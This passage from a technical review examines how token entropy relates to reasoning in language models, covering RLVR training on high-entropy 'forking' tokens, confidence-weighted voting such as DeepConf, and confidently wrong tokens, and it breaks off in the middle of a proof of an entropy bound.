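The researchers suspect that alignment tuning mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that pretraining had already created. To test this, they had the pretrained model Llama-3-70B write answers while a small assistant model supplied a single word whenever the large model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words were supplied early in the output, and the large model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. On multiple-choice questions the drop was slower but still substantial. A few typical opening words, such as "Sure",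 therefore seem to be enough to make a pretrained model write much more predictably.

The effect of alignment tuning is much weaker for mathematical and scientific reasoning. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.31 for the pretrained Llama-3-70B, 1.28 for its assistant version and 1.23 for a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The low temperature shrinks these differences, but Papamichalis and Ruane also found small differences when they compared models on identical text. Instruction tuning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's average entropy on the mathematics solutions only from 0.49 to 0.45 nats, and it raised that of the mathematics version of the model from 0.71 to 0.77. Alignment tuning explains a lot about why assistants open their answers so predictably, but pretraining and the preceding text matter more in the middle of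 a calculation.

### Reinforcement learning keeps most of the pattern

Reasoning models often go through a further training stage, RLVR. To test how much this stage changes where a model is confident or uncertain, Wang and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B for 1,360 steps with DAPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The final model wrote 16 answers to each question in six benchmarks. The researchers then scored these answers with versions of the model from different points in training and marked the 20% of positions where each version was most uncertain.

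The final model shared 86.67% of those positions with the pretrained one, while two unrelated selections would share about 20%. The positions that differed, 2.7% of all positions, left the top fifth, and an equal number entered it. Most of the change happened in two short periods. The overlap with the pretrained model fell from 98.7% at step 112 to 93% at step 160, stayed there until step 800, and then fell to 87% by step 864.

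A high overlap shows that training preserved the ranking of positions by entropy, but not how much the entropy changed at each one. Training mainly changed the positions that were already uncertain (see the previous section), and the more uncertain a position was in the pretrained model, the more entropy it tended to gain.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared whole distributions instead of rankings. They took answers to the 2024 AIME written by two RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and, at every position, calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained model's distribution and the pretrained model's. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches ln 2 when they have no token in common. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO and at more than 98% for the version trained with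 SimpleRL, which sets stricter limits on how far training can move the model.

The team calculated these percentages from distributions truncated by nucleus sampling, which hides small differences at confident positions, but found the same sparsity with estimates of the full distributions. Mistral-Small-24B, a model from another company, also showed it. Training on worked examples instead of rewards changed many more positions, so the sparsity isn't a general feature of further training.

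The tokens at unchanged positions were mostly numerals, operators and other parts of formulas, like the tokens at the confident end of Wang and colleagues' ranking. But DAPO also changed some predictions that the pretrained model had been confident about, while SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated at uncertain positions. The difference seems to depend partly on a DAPO setting that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a tighter limit on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller share of the large changes fell on confident predictions.

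## Do the few uncertain tokens decide where the reasoning goes?

The most uncertain fifth of tokens are called forking tokens, from the idea that they set the direction of the reasoning and the other tokens follow it. High entropy alone doesn't show that a token sets the direction, because a model can assign similar probabilities to "gives" and "equals" when either word would lead to the same answer.

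The direct way to find a fork is to return to a position, make the model take a different token, let it finish many times and see whether its answers change. Researchers used this kind of resampling to find forking tokens in 2024, but *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it as computationally demanding. Yao and colleagues also point to earlier work on "critical tokens", which strongly influence wrong answers; replacing them changes what the model does. Using entropy as a guide takes much less computation, because the model computes the whole probability distribution anyway. Wang and colleagues tested this guide in two experiments, one on how a model samples and one on how it learns.

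### Separate temperatures for forks and other tokens

In the sampling experiment, the temperature at each position depended on the entropy there:

$$T'_t = \begin{cases} T_{\text{high}} & \text{if } H_t > 0.672 \\ T_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues varied the temperature either at the forks or at the other positions, kept the rest at 1, and recorded the average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced the score much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved the score, while raising it elsewhere gave much worse results and could make the model write nonsense.

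Part of this result is arithmetic. Where one token has a probability of 99.9% and another has 0.1%, halving the temperature cuts the unlikely token from one draw in a thousand to about one in a million, so the text would hardly change even if the token at that position were vital. By contrast, doubling the temperature raises the unlikely token's probability to 3.1%, so a trace with 5,000 such positions would contain about 150 unlikely tokens instead of 5.

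The nonsense is therefore also evidence about the confident tokens, because the reasoning fails when the model starts getting them wrong. The scaffolding reading predicts this, though scattered errors would damage almost any text. The effect of lowering the temperature at the forks is harder to dismiss, because the model's answers got worse even though it followed its own first choice there more often.

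### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The second experiment changed RLVR. In DAPO, the algorithm Wang and colleagues used, the model writes several answers to a question, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $R^i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm converts the reward into an advantage, which compares the answer with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training raises the probability of all the tokens in a correct answer, including those that did not help make it correct.

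Wang and colleagues added a mask that keeps only the uncertain tokens:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o^i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}\!\left[H_t^i \ge \tau\right]\,\min\!\left(r_t^i \hat{A}^i,\ \text{clip}(r_t^i,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\,\hat{A}^i\right)\right]$$

Here $|o^i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $r_t^i$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for tokens with entropy of at least $\tau$ and 0 for the rest, and $\tau$ is set so that 20% of the tokens in each batch reach it.

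The mask removes confident tokens from the weight update but leaves them in the text. The model still generates every one of them and uses them to predict the tokens that follow.

Wang and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen3 models, trained them on mathematics questions and sampled 16 answers to each test question. The table compares training on all tokens with training on the top 20%. Lengths are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

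| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.83 → 63.54 (+7.71) | 45.63 → 56.67 (+11.04) | 5,849 → 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.21 → 50.42 (+5.21) | 38.13 → 42.92 (+4.79) | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.33 → 34.58 (+1.25) | 25.42 → 26.25 (+0.83) | 4,022 → 5,508 |

The two larger models improved and the 8B model stayed about the same. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the 8B model on the bottom 80% of tokens, it did much worse. The exact cut-off mattered less. Keeping 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens made little difference to the 8B model, while the larger models did slightly worse at 10% than at 20%. The 32B model's advantage also carried over to coding problems, which were not in its training data.

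These gains are real, but the large ones are limited to AIME. Each AIME has 30 questions, so 7.71 points is a little over two questions. On the other four benchmarks, the 32B model gained between 0.1 and 2.9 points. The answers also became 24% to 61% longer when training discarded the confident tokens' gradients, and some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

### Why confident tokens teach so little

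The size of a training update depends on the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would make a sampled token more likely. At a temperature of 1, the log-probability of the sampled token $k$ is

$$\ln p_k = z_k - \ln \sum_{i} e^{z_i}$$

and its derivative with respect to each score $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_k}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j=k] - p_j$$

The gradient is a one-hot vector, with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token, minus the model's distribution. If the model has only two options, the gradient's length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_k)$.

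| Split | Token sampled | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9/0.1 | The likely one | 0.0014 |
| 99.9/0.1 | The unlikely one | 1.41 |
| 60/40 | The likelier one | 0.57 |
| 60/40 | The less likely one | 0.85 |

The usual token at the confident position has a gradient 400 times smaller than that of the likelier token at the fork. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_k)$ for any number of options. It also shows that the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p_k$ at every layer of the network, up to constants. In the paper's measurements of a 7B Qwen model, the gradient of all the weights roughly followed the same rule.

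The exception is the one draw in a thousand that produces the unlikely token. Its gradient is a thousand times larger than the usual one, so it accounts for half of the average gradient size at that position. The entropy mask still discards it, because entropy is the same whichever token the model draws. If the model writes a wrong digit where it was 99.9% sure of the right one, training on the top 20% leaves out that token's gradient.

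A small gradient means the model has little left to learn from a token. In the algebra line from the previous section, the model copies "x² − 5x + 6" from the question almost without error, so training has almost nothing to correct there. But the calculation that follows still depends on the polynomial. If the model were bad at copying, those same symbols would have high entropy and the mask would keep them.

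The redundancy and scaffolding readings both predict that dropping the most confident tokens from the update does little harm, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. That would require removing the tokens from the text itself.

Gradient size doesn't fully explain the result either. The bottom 80% of tokens by entropy includes some where the model was nearly as uncertain as in a 60/40 split. Those tokens have substantial gradients, yet training on the bottom 80% went badly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model explored less, because average entropy fell sharply in that run and left it fewer alternatives to try. Entropy stayed higher when training used the top 20% of tokens than when it used the top 10%, the top 50% or all of them.

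More recent results suggest that entropy is a poor general measure of healthy exploration. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that average token entropy did not consistently predict which objectives led to better reasoning performance. Entropy stayed higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so a high average can partly reflect confusion.

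### How much a token can reveal about the outcome

He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about confident tokens through information theory. They asked how much the next token $o_t$ reveals, on average, about the reward $r$, given the text so far $s_t$. A choice can't reveal more than its own uncertainty, so

$$I(o_t;\, r \mid s_t) \le H_t$$

At the 99.9/0.1 position, the choice of token can therefore reveal at most 0.008 nats about where the reasoning goes, compared with 0.673 nats at the 60/40 position. The actual amount may be lower, since a choice of wording can have high entropy and reveal nothing about the reasoning that follows.

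The limit applies to the average effect of the choice, so a token can be essential even if the choice gives very little information about the outcome. Suppose a model writes the right digit 99.9% of the time and solves the problem in half of those cases, but never solves it after writing the wrong digit. The right digit is essential, but the choice gives only about 0.0007 nats of information about the outcome because the model almost never writes the wrong one.

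Entropy also doesn't indicate whether training should make a token more or less likely. That depends on whether the answer was right. He et al. therefore divided tokens into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the token's entropy was above average, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time.

In right answers, training on the low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the high-entropy ones to reach the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME. It also ended 12% behind in the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. In wrong answers, training on the high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on the low-entropy ones. The low-entropy tokens sped up learning early on, but the gains soon levelled off. Rewarding the low-entropy tokens of right answers also made the model's entropy collapse.

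### Does the top-20% result hold up elsewhere?

As a baseline for their own method, He and colleagues also repeated the top-20% training on two models. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, repeated it on three more models using GRPO, the algorithm that DAPO extends. The table shows both sets of results beside the original ones. The studies used different benchmarks, so only the score differences within each study are comparable.

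| Model | Algorithm for all tokens | All tokens (%) | Top 20% (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | DAPO | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | DAPO | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 47.2 | 47.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 29.1 | 29.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 18.5 | 17.9 | −0.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-8k | DAPO | 55.1 | 53.7 | −1.4 |
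| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 12.2 | 11.6 | −0.5 |

Differences of less than a point are too small to mean much, especially in Lv and colleagues' results, which come from one random seed. But the pattern across model sizes is consistent. The mask slightly hurts models of 3B and below, makes almost no difference at 7B to 8B, and helps at 14B and 32B. The replications stop at 7B, so the claim that training on forks *improves* a model still depends on the original two runs. The weaker claim, that a model can learn about as well without gradients from the other 80% of tokens, has better support.

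All eight models also belong to the Qwen family or derive from it. Wang and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B, but it at first got only about 1% of the training questions right, so they had to start it off with worked answers from Qwen3-32B. The top-20% version scored higher, but both scored so low that the researchers call the result less convincing.

Lv and colleagues' own method combines entropy with the probability of the token actually drawn:

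$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\ln p_k}{H_t}$$

This relative surprisal index is close to 1 for a highly predictable token and strongly negative for one that is surprising given the distribution. Dropping tokens at both extremes raised the 3B model's accuracy from 18.5% to 21.8%. Dropping only the predictable tokens left it at 18.5%, and dropping only the surprising ones raised it to 19.1%. The predictable tokens' gradients seem to have made no difference on their own, as the derivation would suggest, but that doesn't explain why dropping both kinds worked so much better.

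### The opposite recipe also works

Yang, Luo and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same gradient formula. Since all tokens share the model's weights, the large gradients of unlikely tokens also change the predictions for likely ones. They found that training only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of confident tokens more than training on those confident tokens did. Slightly fewer than half of the tokens in correct answers that already had a probability above 0.75 became more likely after an update, although all of them should have.

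They proposed two methods to protect the confident tokens. One gives unlikely tokens less weight, and the other updates the unlikely tokens first, then the likely ones, so the second update can repair damage from the first. On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the two methods together improved on GRPO by 46.2% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) explains how both methods can succeed. Wang and colleagues made 16 weight updates from each batch of answers, whereas Yang, Luo and colleagues made 2. Each update moves the model further from the version that wrote the answers, which moves the ratio $r_t$ away from 1. The variance of that ratio grows roughly with $(1-p)^2$, so the ratios for unlikely tokens change most and are the first to reach the clipping limits, where those tokens stop contributing to the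 updates.

Unlikely tokens dominate the gradient when there are few updates per batch, so damping them helps. With many updates, clipping removes the most erratic of these tokens, and the uncertain tokens that remain are a steadier source of learning. The paper's measurements on Qwen2.5-7B show this reversal. Lv and colleagues, who made 8 updates per batch, found that neither recipe changed GRPO's accuracy by more than a point. How much a confident token contributes to training therefore depends on the training settings as well as the token.

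Other researchers keep the confident tokens in training but treat them differently from the uncertain ones. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) trains on both kinds together under different constraints, on the view that confident tokens carry knowledge worth preserving. Yao and colleagues' HTPO drops the gradients of some of the most confident tokens in right answers to hard questions, but penalizes confident tokens in wrong answers as usual. It beat DAPO by 8.6 points on the 2024 AIME and 6.7 on the 2025 exam. Because HTPO also changes how it trains uncertain tokens, we can't attribute those gains solely to its treatment of confident ones.

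The clearest evidence that confident tokens carry useful information comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a text and a stronger teacher model grades each token. In *TIP* (2026), training on the more uncertain half of the tokens matched or beat training on all of them on most benchmarks, but training on a smaller share often did worse. *TIP* attributes the drop to leaving out tokens where the student was confident but the teacher disagreed. The teacher's grades flag such a mistake directly, whereas RLVR can correct it only after the student samples the alternative.

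### Does entropy pick out the right tokens?

Even if a few tokens do decide the outcome, entropy may be only a rough way to find them. Fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning, as the previous section reported. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly routine items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. Words that signal a change of direction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", appeared frequently among the 1% with the lowest probability.

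This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' ranking, which has "wait" near the top, but the two lists were compiled differently. Wang and colleagues averaged each word's entropy over all its occurrences, while the later study selected individual positions. A "Wait" that interrupts an otherwise confident passage would have a low probability but not necessarily a high entropy.

Papamichalis and Ruane showed how much the choice of uncertain tokens depends on the definition of uncertainty. When they ranked positions in a distilled Qwen model's traces by uncertainty about substance, leaving out connectives and formatting, only 59% of the original top 20% stayed in the top 20%. They also tried rewarding one kind of entropy or the other during training and found no clear difference in results. That test was weak because the model had only 0.5B parameters and solved so few problems that most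 groups of answers contained no correct answer to learn from.

### Branching where the model is uncertain

EAGer, a generation method from Scalena and colleagues, applies the forking idea without any training. People usually get many attempts at a problem by sampling, say, 32 complete traces. EAGer starts with one. Whenever the entropy reaches a threshold, it splits the trace in two, continuing one copy with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely. It stops splitting when it reaches the maximum number of traces.

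This saves tokens because the branches share the text before the split, which the model writes only once. The larger saving comes from easy questions, where the entropy rarely reaches the threshold and the method may finish with a single trace.

On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-4B solved 80% of the problems at least once with full parallel sampling and 77% with branching alone, while SmolLM-3B solved 53% and 43%. On a set of difficult science questions, branching raised Qwen3-4B's score from 75% to 79% and SmolLM-3B's from 49% to 59%. A fuller version of the method spends the saved budget on problems with no correct attempt yet, which brought the AIME scores to 83% and 73%. This version requires the correct answers, so it suits producing training data but not ordinary use. A version that doesn't require them gives extra attempts to questions that reached the maximum number of branches, and it used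 up to 64% fewer tokens than full sampling.

Uncertain positions are evidently reasonable places to look for alternatives. But the saving is only partly evidence that the individual branch points matter, because much of it comes from making fewer attempts at easy questions. A comparison with the same number of branches at random positions would isolate the effect of where the branches are placed.

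### Changing a few tokens and keeping the rest

The best evidence that a few tokens decide the outcome comes from an experiment that changed them. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team had the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B answer AIME questions while an RLVR-trained version computed its own next-token distribution at every position. Where the two distributions differed by more than a set amount, the trained model supplied the next token, and the pretrained model continued from there. The team also did the reverse, inserting the pretrained model's tokens into the trained model's answers.

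| Training method | Direction of swap | Tokens changed per answer | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained into pretrained | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Pretrained into trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| DAPO | Trained into pretrained | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 |
| DAPO | Pretrained into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |

Changing 4% to 8% of the pretrained model's tokens was enough to give it the full benefit of training, and changing 5% to 10% of the trained model's tokens removed that benefit. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so the effect came from many small token choices spread through the answer.

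The swapped positions differ from forking tokens because the team chose them by disagreement between the models. Under DAPO, some were places where the pretrained model had been confident, while a high-entropy position where both models are undecided in the same way would never be swapped. The experiment also leaves more than 90% of the text in place. It shows that the pretrained model can write that text well enough, but not that the trained model could reach its answers without it.

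Most of the substitute tokens that ruined the trained model's answers made sense in context, and a human reader might have treated some as interchangeable with the originals.

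## Are confident tokens correct?

Methods that drop confident text or check only uncertain text assume that the model makes few errors where it is confident. This assumption is hard to test token by token because the tokens in a free-form trace aren't labeled as correct or incorrect. Most researchers instead compare the confidence of a whole trace with the correctness of its final answer.

### Correct traces have lower entropy

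In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each of the 500 MATH500 questions 20 times. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 of them, which let the researchers control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The wrong answers had higher mean entropy on 88% of these questions. The average increase was 112% and the median was 84%.

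Entropy is less useful for judging a single answer. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one has the higher mean entropy about 75% of the time. This probability, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for a score that is no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one.

Wrong answers also had lower entropy on questions the model usually failed than on easy questions, where its occasional mistakes tend to come with uncertainty. Entropy is therefore least useful for detecting mistakes the model makes nearly every time, because they look more like its normal writing.

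Other studies also find an overall link between confidence and correctness. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, report lower entropy for correct answers in tests of Llama and Gemma models. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network to predict from token confidence scores alone whether a trace was correct. Stretches of 64 tokens near the end of a trace were generally more informative than earlier ones. Because these stretches are close to the final answer, their confidence scores may partly reflect how settled that answer is.

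In *EDIS* (2026), wrong solutions had 1.7 to 3.6 times as many sudden jumps or drops in entropy as correct ones. But these are raw counts, and wrong solutions tend to be longer, which probably explains some of the difference.

The link between confidence and correctness mostly disappears for single steps. *InfoDensity* confirmed that correct traces end at lower entropy. It also tested whether the change in average entropy from one step to the next could identify the first wrong step in human-labeled solutions. Across five models, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The models were scoring solutions from an existing dataset, so the result might differ for mistakes in solutions they write themselves.

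### DeepConf: voting with the confident traces

Fu and colleagues' DeepConf uses the link between confidence and correctness to improve majority voting, in which a model writes many traces for one question and the most common answer wins. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete traces. The program scores each token's confidence from the 20 most probable options at that position, using the formula in the first section.
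2. It averages these scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. A trace's overall score is its lowest window average.
3. It sets a threshold that only the top 10% of the 16 traces reach. (A more cautious version uses the top 90%.)
4. The model writes more traces, and the program abandons each one as soon as its latest window falls below the threshold.
5. The remaining traces vote, with more confident traces counting for more. The process ends when one answer has 95% of the total weight or the number of traces reaches 512.

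The window matters because average confidence over a whole trace can hide a low-confidence passage. DeepSeek-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, averaged about 26,000 tokens per trace on the 2025 AIME, so one window covers only 8% of a typical trace.

Weighting can also change the winner. If three traces answer 103 with a confidence of 11 each and two answer 109 with a confidence of 17 each, 103 wins a plain vote but loses the weighted vote 33 to 34.

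The table compares the stricter version with plain voting over 512 traces. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Token counts are the total for all questions in a competition.

| Model | Competition | Majority vote (%) | DeepConf (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 401 → 124 (−69%) |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 449 → 160 (−64%) |
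| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 243 → 114 (−53%) |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 276 → 155 (−44%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 323 → 49 (−85%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 409 → 97 (−76%) |

Most of the saving comes from abandoning weak traces, and the rest comes from stopping once the traces agree, which plain voting could also do. Without the 95% rule, DeepSeek-8B used 185 million tokens on the AIME, so abandoning traces accounts for 216 million of the 277 million tokens saved. For Qwen3-32B, it accounts for 74 million of 129 million.

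The accuracy gains are also uneven. Fu and colleagues tested the filter on complete sets of 512 traces, for 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Keeping the 10% of traces with the highest confidence in their least confident window raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.4%, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME from 82.6% to 77.9%. When the filter used average confidence over the whole trace instead, GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT fell from 92.9% to 80.3%.

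Filtering out low-confidence traces backfires when the most confident traces share a wrong answer, because it removes the traces that would have outvoted them. Fu and colleagues name high confidence in wrong reasoning as a key limitation of the method.

DeepConf's token savings also provide little evidence about whether confident tokens are redundant, because the method cuts off uncertain traces and keeps every token of the confident ones.

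### Tokens a stronger model rejects

One way to look for mistakes at individual tokens is to have a stronger teacher model grade a student's text, as in on-policy distillation. The usual measure of disagreement between their distributions at a position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_t = \sum_{j} p^{S}_{t,j} \ln \frac{p^{S}_{t,j}}{p^{T}_{t,j}}$$

where $S$ stands for the student and $T$ for the teacher. If the student puts almost all its probability on one token, $D_t$ is roughly $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token. It is about 0.1 if the teacher gives the token 90% and 4.6 if the teacher gives it 1%.

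Cui (2025), in *Beyond the Fork*, applied this measure to more than 300,000 tokens that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct generated on level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH500. The teacher was Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on. A dense cluster of the student's tokens had near-zero entropy but very high divergence from the teacher. These tokens were more common in solutions with wrong final answers.

Cui calls these tokens "silent errors", but many of them may not be errors. The two highest-ranked were formatting tokens, including the bracket that opens a displayed formula, and "To" and "First" also ranked high. A teacher model that writes in a different style will give such tokens low probability even when the mathematics is correct. The ranking also favors tokens with almost no entropy, because it divides divergence by entropy. A token with a divergence of 0.05 and an entropy of 0.001 scores 50, while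 one with a divergence of 4 and an entropy of 0.1 scores 40.

*TIP* found the same kind of token in a larger study of several model pairs. Tokens with low entropy and strong disagreement with the teacher made up 3% to 15% of the total, while those with low entropy and agreement with the teacher made up 40% to 47%. Strong disagreement therefore occurred on between 6% and 27% of the confident tokens.

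These disagreements were useful for training. A Qwen3-4B student trained only on the 10% of tokens that best combined confidence and disagreement scored 76.1% on MATH-500, compared with 76.7% when trained on all tokens. Choosing 10% by disagreement alone gave 74.3%. On a travel-planning benchmark, training on 20% of tokens chosen this way beat training on all tokens. *TIP* suggests this is because one confident commitment, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin a whole plan.

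*TIP* also prints three examples of confident tokens that the teacher rejected:

| What the student wrote | Student's probability | Entropy (nats) | Teacher's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "k" in "k · cos(4π/7)" | 99.8% | 0.02 | "2" (50%) |
| "B" in "cot B = sin B / cos B" | 98.2% | 0.12 | "A" (52%) |
| final "0" in "16 + 72 + 72 + 36 + 4 = 190" | 91.2% | 0.40 | "6" (60%) |

The first line isn't a mistake, since the problem uses k. The other two lines are wrong, but the errors began before the tokens in the table. The cotangent is cosine over sine, so the formula was already inverted when the student wrote "sin". The sum is 200, so no digit after "19" could make it correct. The teacher's "6" gives 196, the total before the last 4 is added. Both tokens also have entropies well above the 0.01 cut-off for near-deterministic tokens.

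None of these studies reports how often a token with an entropy below 0.01 is wrong. They show that a stronger model often rejects confident tokens, but some rejections concern only style or tokens that follow an earlier error, so counting them all overstates the number of mistakes.

### Errors the model repeats

Studies of factual questions give clearer evidence of confident errors because each question has a known short answer. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers that models gave despite having the right information. Between 9% and 43% of these answers had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found similar cases in Llama and Gemma models. These answers don't involve long reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to chain-of-thought traces.

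Asking a model the same question several times doesn't always reveal its errors, because it may repeat them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied these repeated errors. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became more so. All four types of detection method in the study struggled to catch them. This fits *REWIND*'s finding that wrong answers had higher confidence on questions the model usually failed, and it may explain some of DeepConf's losses.

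Reinforcement learning may make such errors harder to remove. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* that RLVR can accidentally reinforce a wrong line of reasoning. Standard methods then penalize it no more than any other wrong answer, so it can keep a large share of the probability, leaving less for better attempts.

### How one slip makes later tokens confident and wrong

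Suppose a school buys 17 boxes of 24 pens, throws away 18 faulty pens and divides the rest equally among 10 classes. Each class should get 39 pens, because 17 × 24 = 408, 408 − 18 = 390 and 390 ÷ 10 = 39. Suppose also that a model solving this problem gives "0" a 70% probability and "1" a 30% probability for the middle digit of 408, and samples "1". Its solution then reads, "17 × 24 = 418. 418 − 18 = 400. 400 ÷ 10 = 40, so each class gets 40 pens."

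The entropy at the slip is 0.61 nats. After it, the model only has to copy 418 and do two easy calculations, so it can give every digit a probability near 1. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, but the results, 400 and 40, are wrong for the question. If the passage has 30 tokens and the other 29 average 0.01 nats, the average for the whole passage is only 0.03 nats, well below the 0.177 nats that Ding and colleagues measured for correct responses.

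When a model makes a mistake and then reasons correctly from it, it is unclear whether the later steps should count as correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model that drops a pair of parentheses from a logical expression and then simplifies the altered expression correctly. The researchers avoided the problem by discarding everything after the first mistake in each trace.

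In the most direct test, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They changed the result of an earlier step, either adding 1 to the correct value or multiplying it by 10, and had models continue. They then checked whether the entropy of the continuation revealed the change.

Token entropy mostly did not reveal the planted errors. For the highlighted instruction-tuned models, the AUROC of the highest token entropy was exactly 0.500, which is chance level. (A figure that exact could mean that the score barely varied between traces.) For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode it was 0.308, which means that continuations of a wrong value usually had lower peak entropy than continuations of a right one. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, so the activations contained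 information about the errors that hardly affected the models' confidence in the next token.

This result is compatible with the finding in *REWIND* that wrong traces have higher entropy. When a model makes its own mistake, the trace includes the uncertain moment at which it went wrong, which is missing when the mistake is planted.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the points where reasoning went wrong in traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote on competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro judged each segment, and people checked its judgments. More than 85% of these points fell in the first 30% of the trace, and entropy rose sharply at them. The incorrect traces then continued for many more segments that were plausible given the mistake.

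Segments that introduced errors had higher entropy on average, while valid ones mostly had low entropy. But the judge assessed each segment given the ones before it, so a segment that built correctly on an earlier mistake could count as valid. The low-entropy group therefore probably includes many segments like "418 − 18 = 400", where the subtraction is right but the 418 is wrong.

Reasoning models can sometimes recover from a mistake by going back and checking their work. But *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that changing only the conclusion of a correct first step substantially reduced final accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues restarted failed traces from just before the mistake, at least one new attempt succeeded in a little over 20% of cases.

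Low entropy therefore shows only that the model would almost always write the same token after this prefix, not that the prefix is right. In the pen example, someone who read only the uncertain tokens would see the "1" in 418 and could catch the mistake. They would miss it if the model always got 17 × 24 wrong, or if the model was nearly certain of "0" and the "1" was a one-in-a-thousand draw.

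## Does a predictable step carry no information?

The best theoretical case for the redundancy reading is a short proof by Li, Zhong and colleagues that a step of a trace can't add more information about the answer than the step's entropy when the model wrote it. If the model was certain of the step, the step adds no information. The proof is correct, but it doesn't imply that the model could have skipped the step.

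### The entropy bound

Divide a trace into steps $S_1, \dots, S_N$, and let $A$ be the answer. The step entropy $H(S_j \mid S_{<j})$ is the sum of the token entropies in step $j$, given the question and the earlier steps. Mutual information, $I$, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $\bar S_j$ stands for all the steps except $S_j$, the bound is

$$I(S_j; A \mid \bar S_j) \le H(S_j \mid S_{<j})$$

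and the proof takes two lines:

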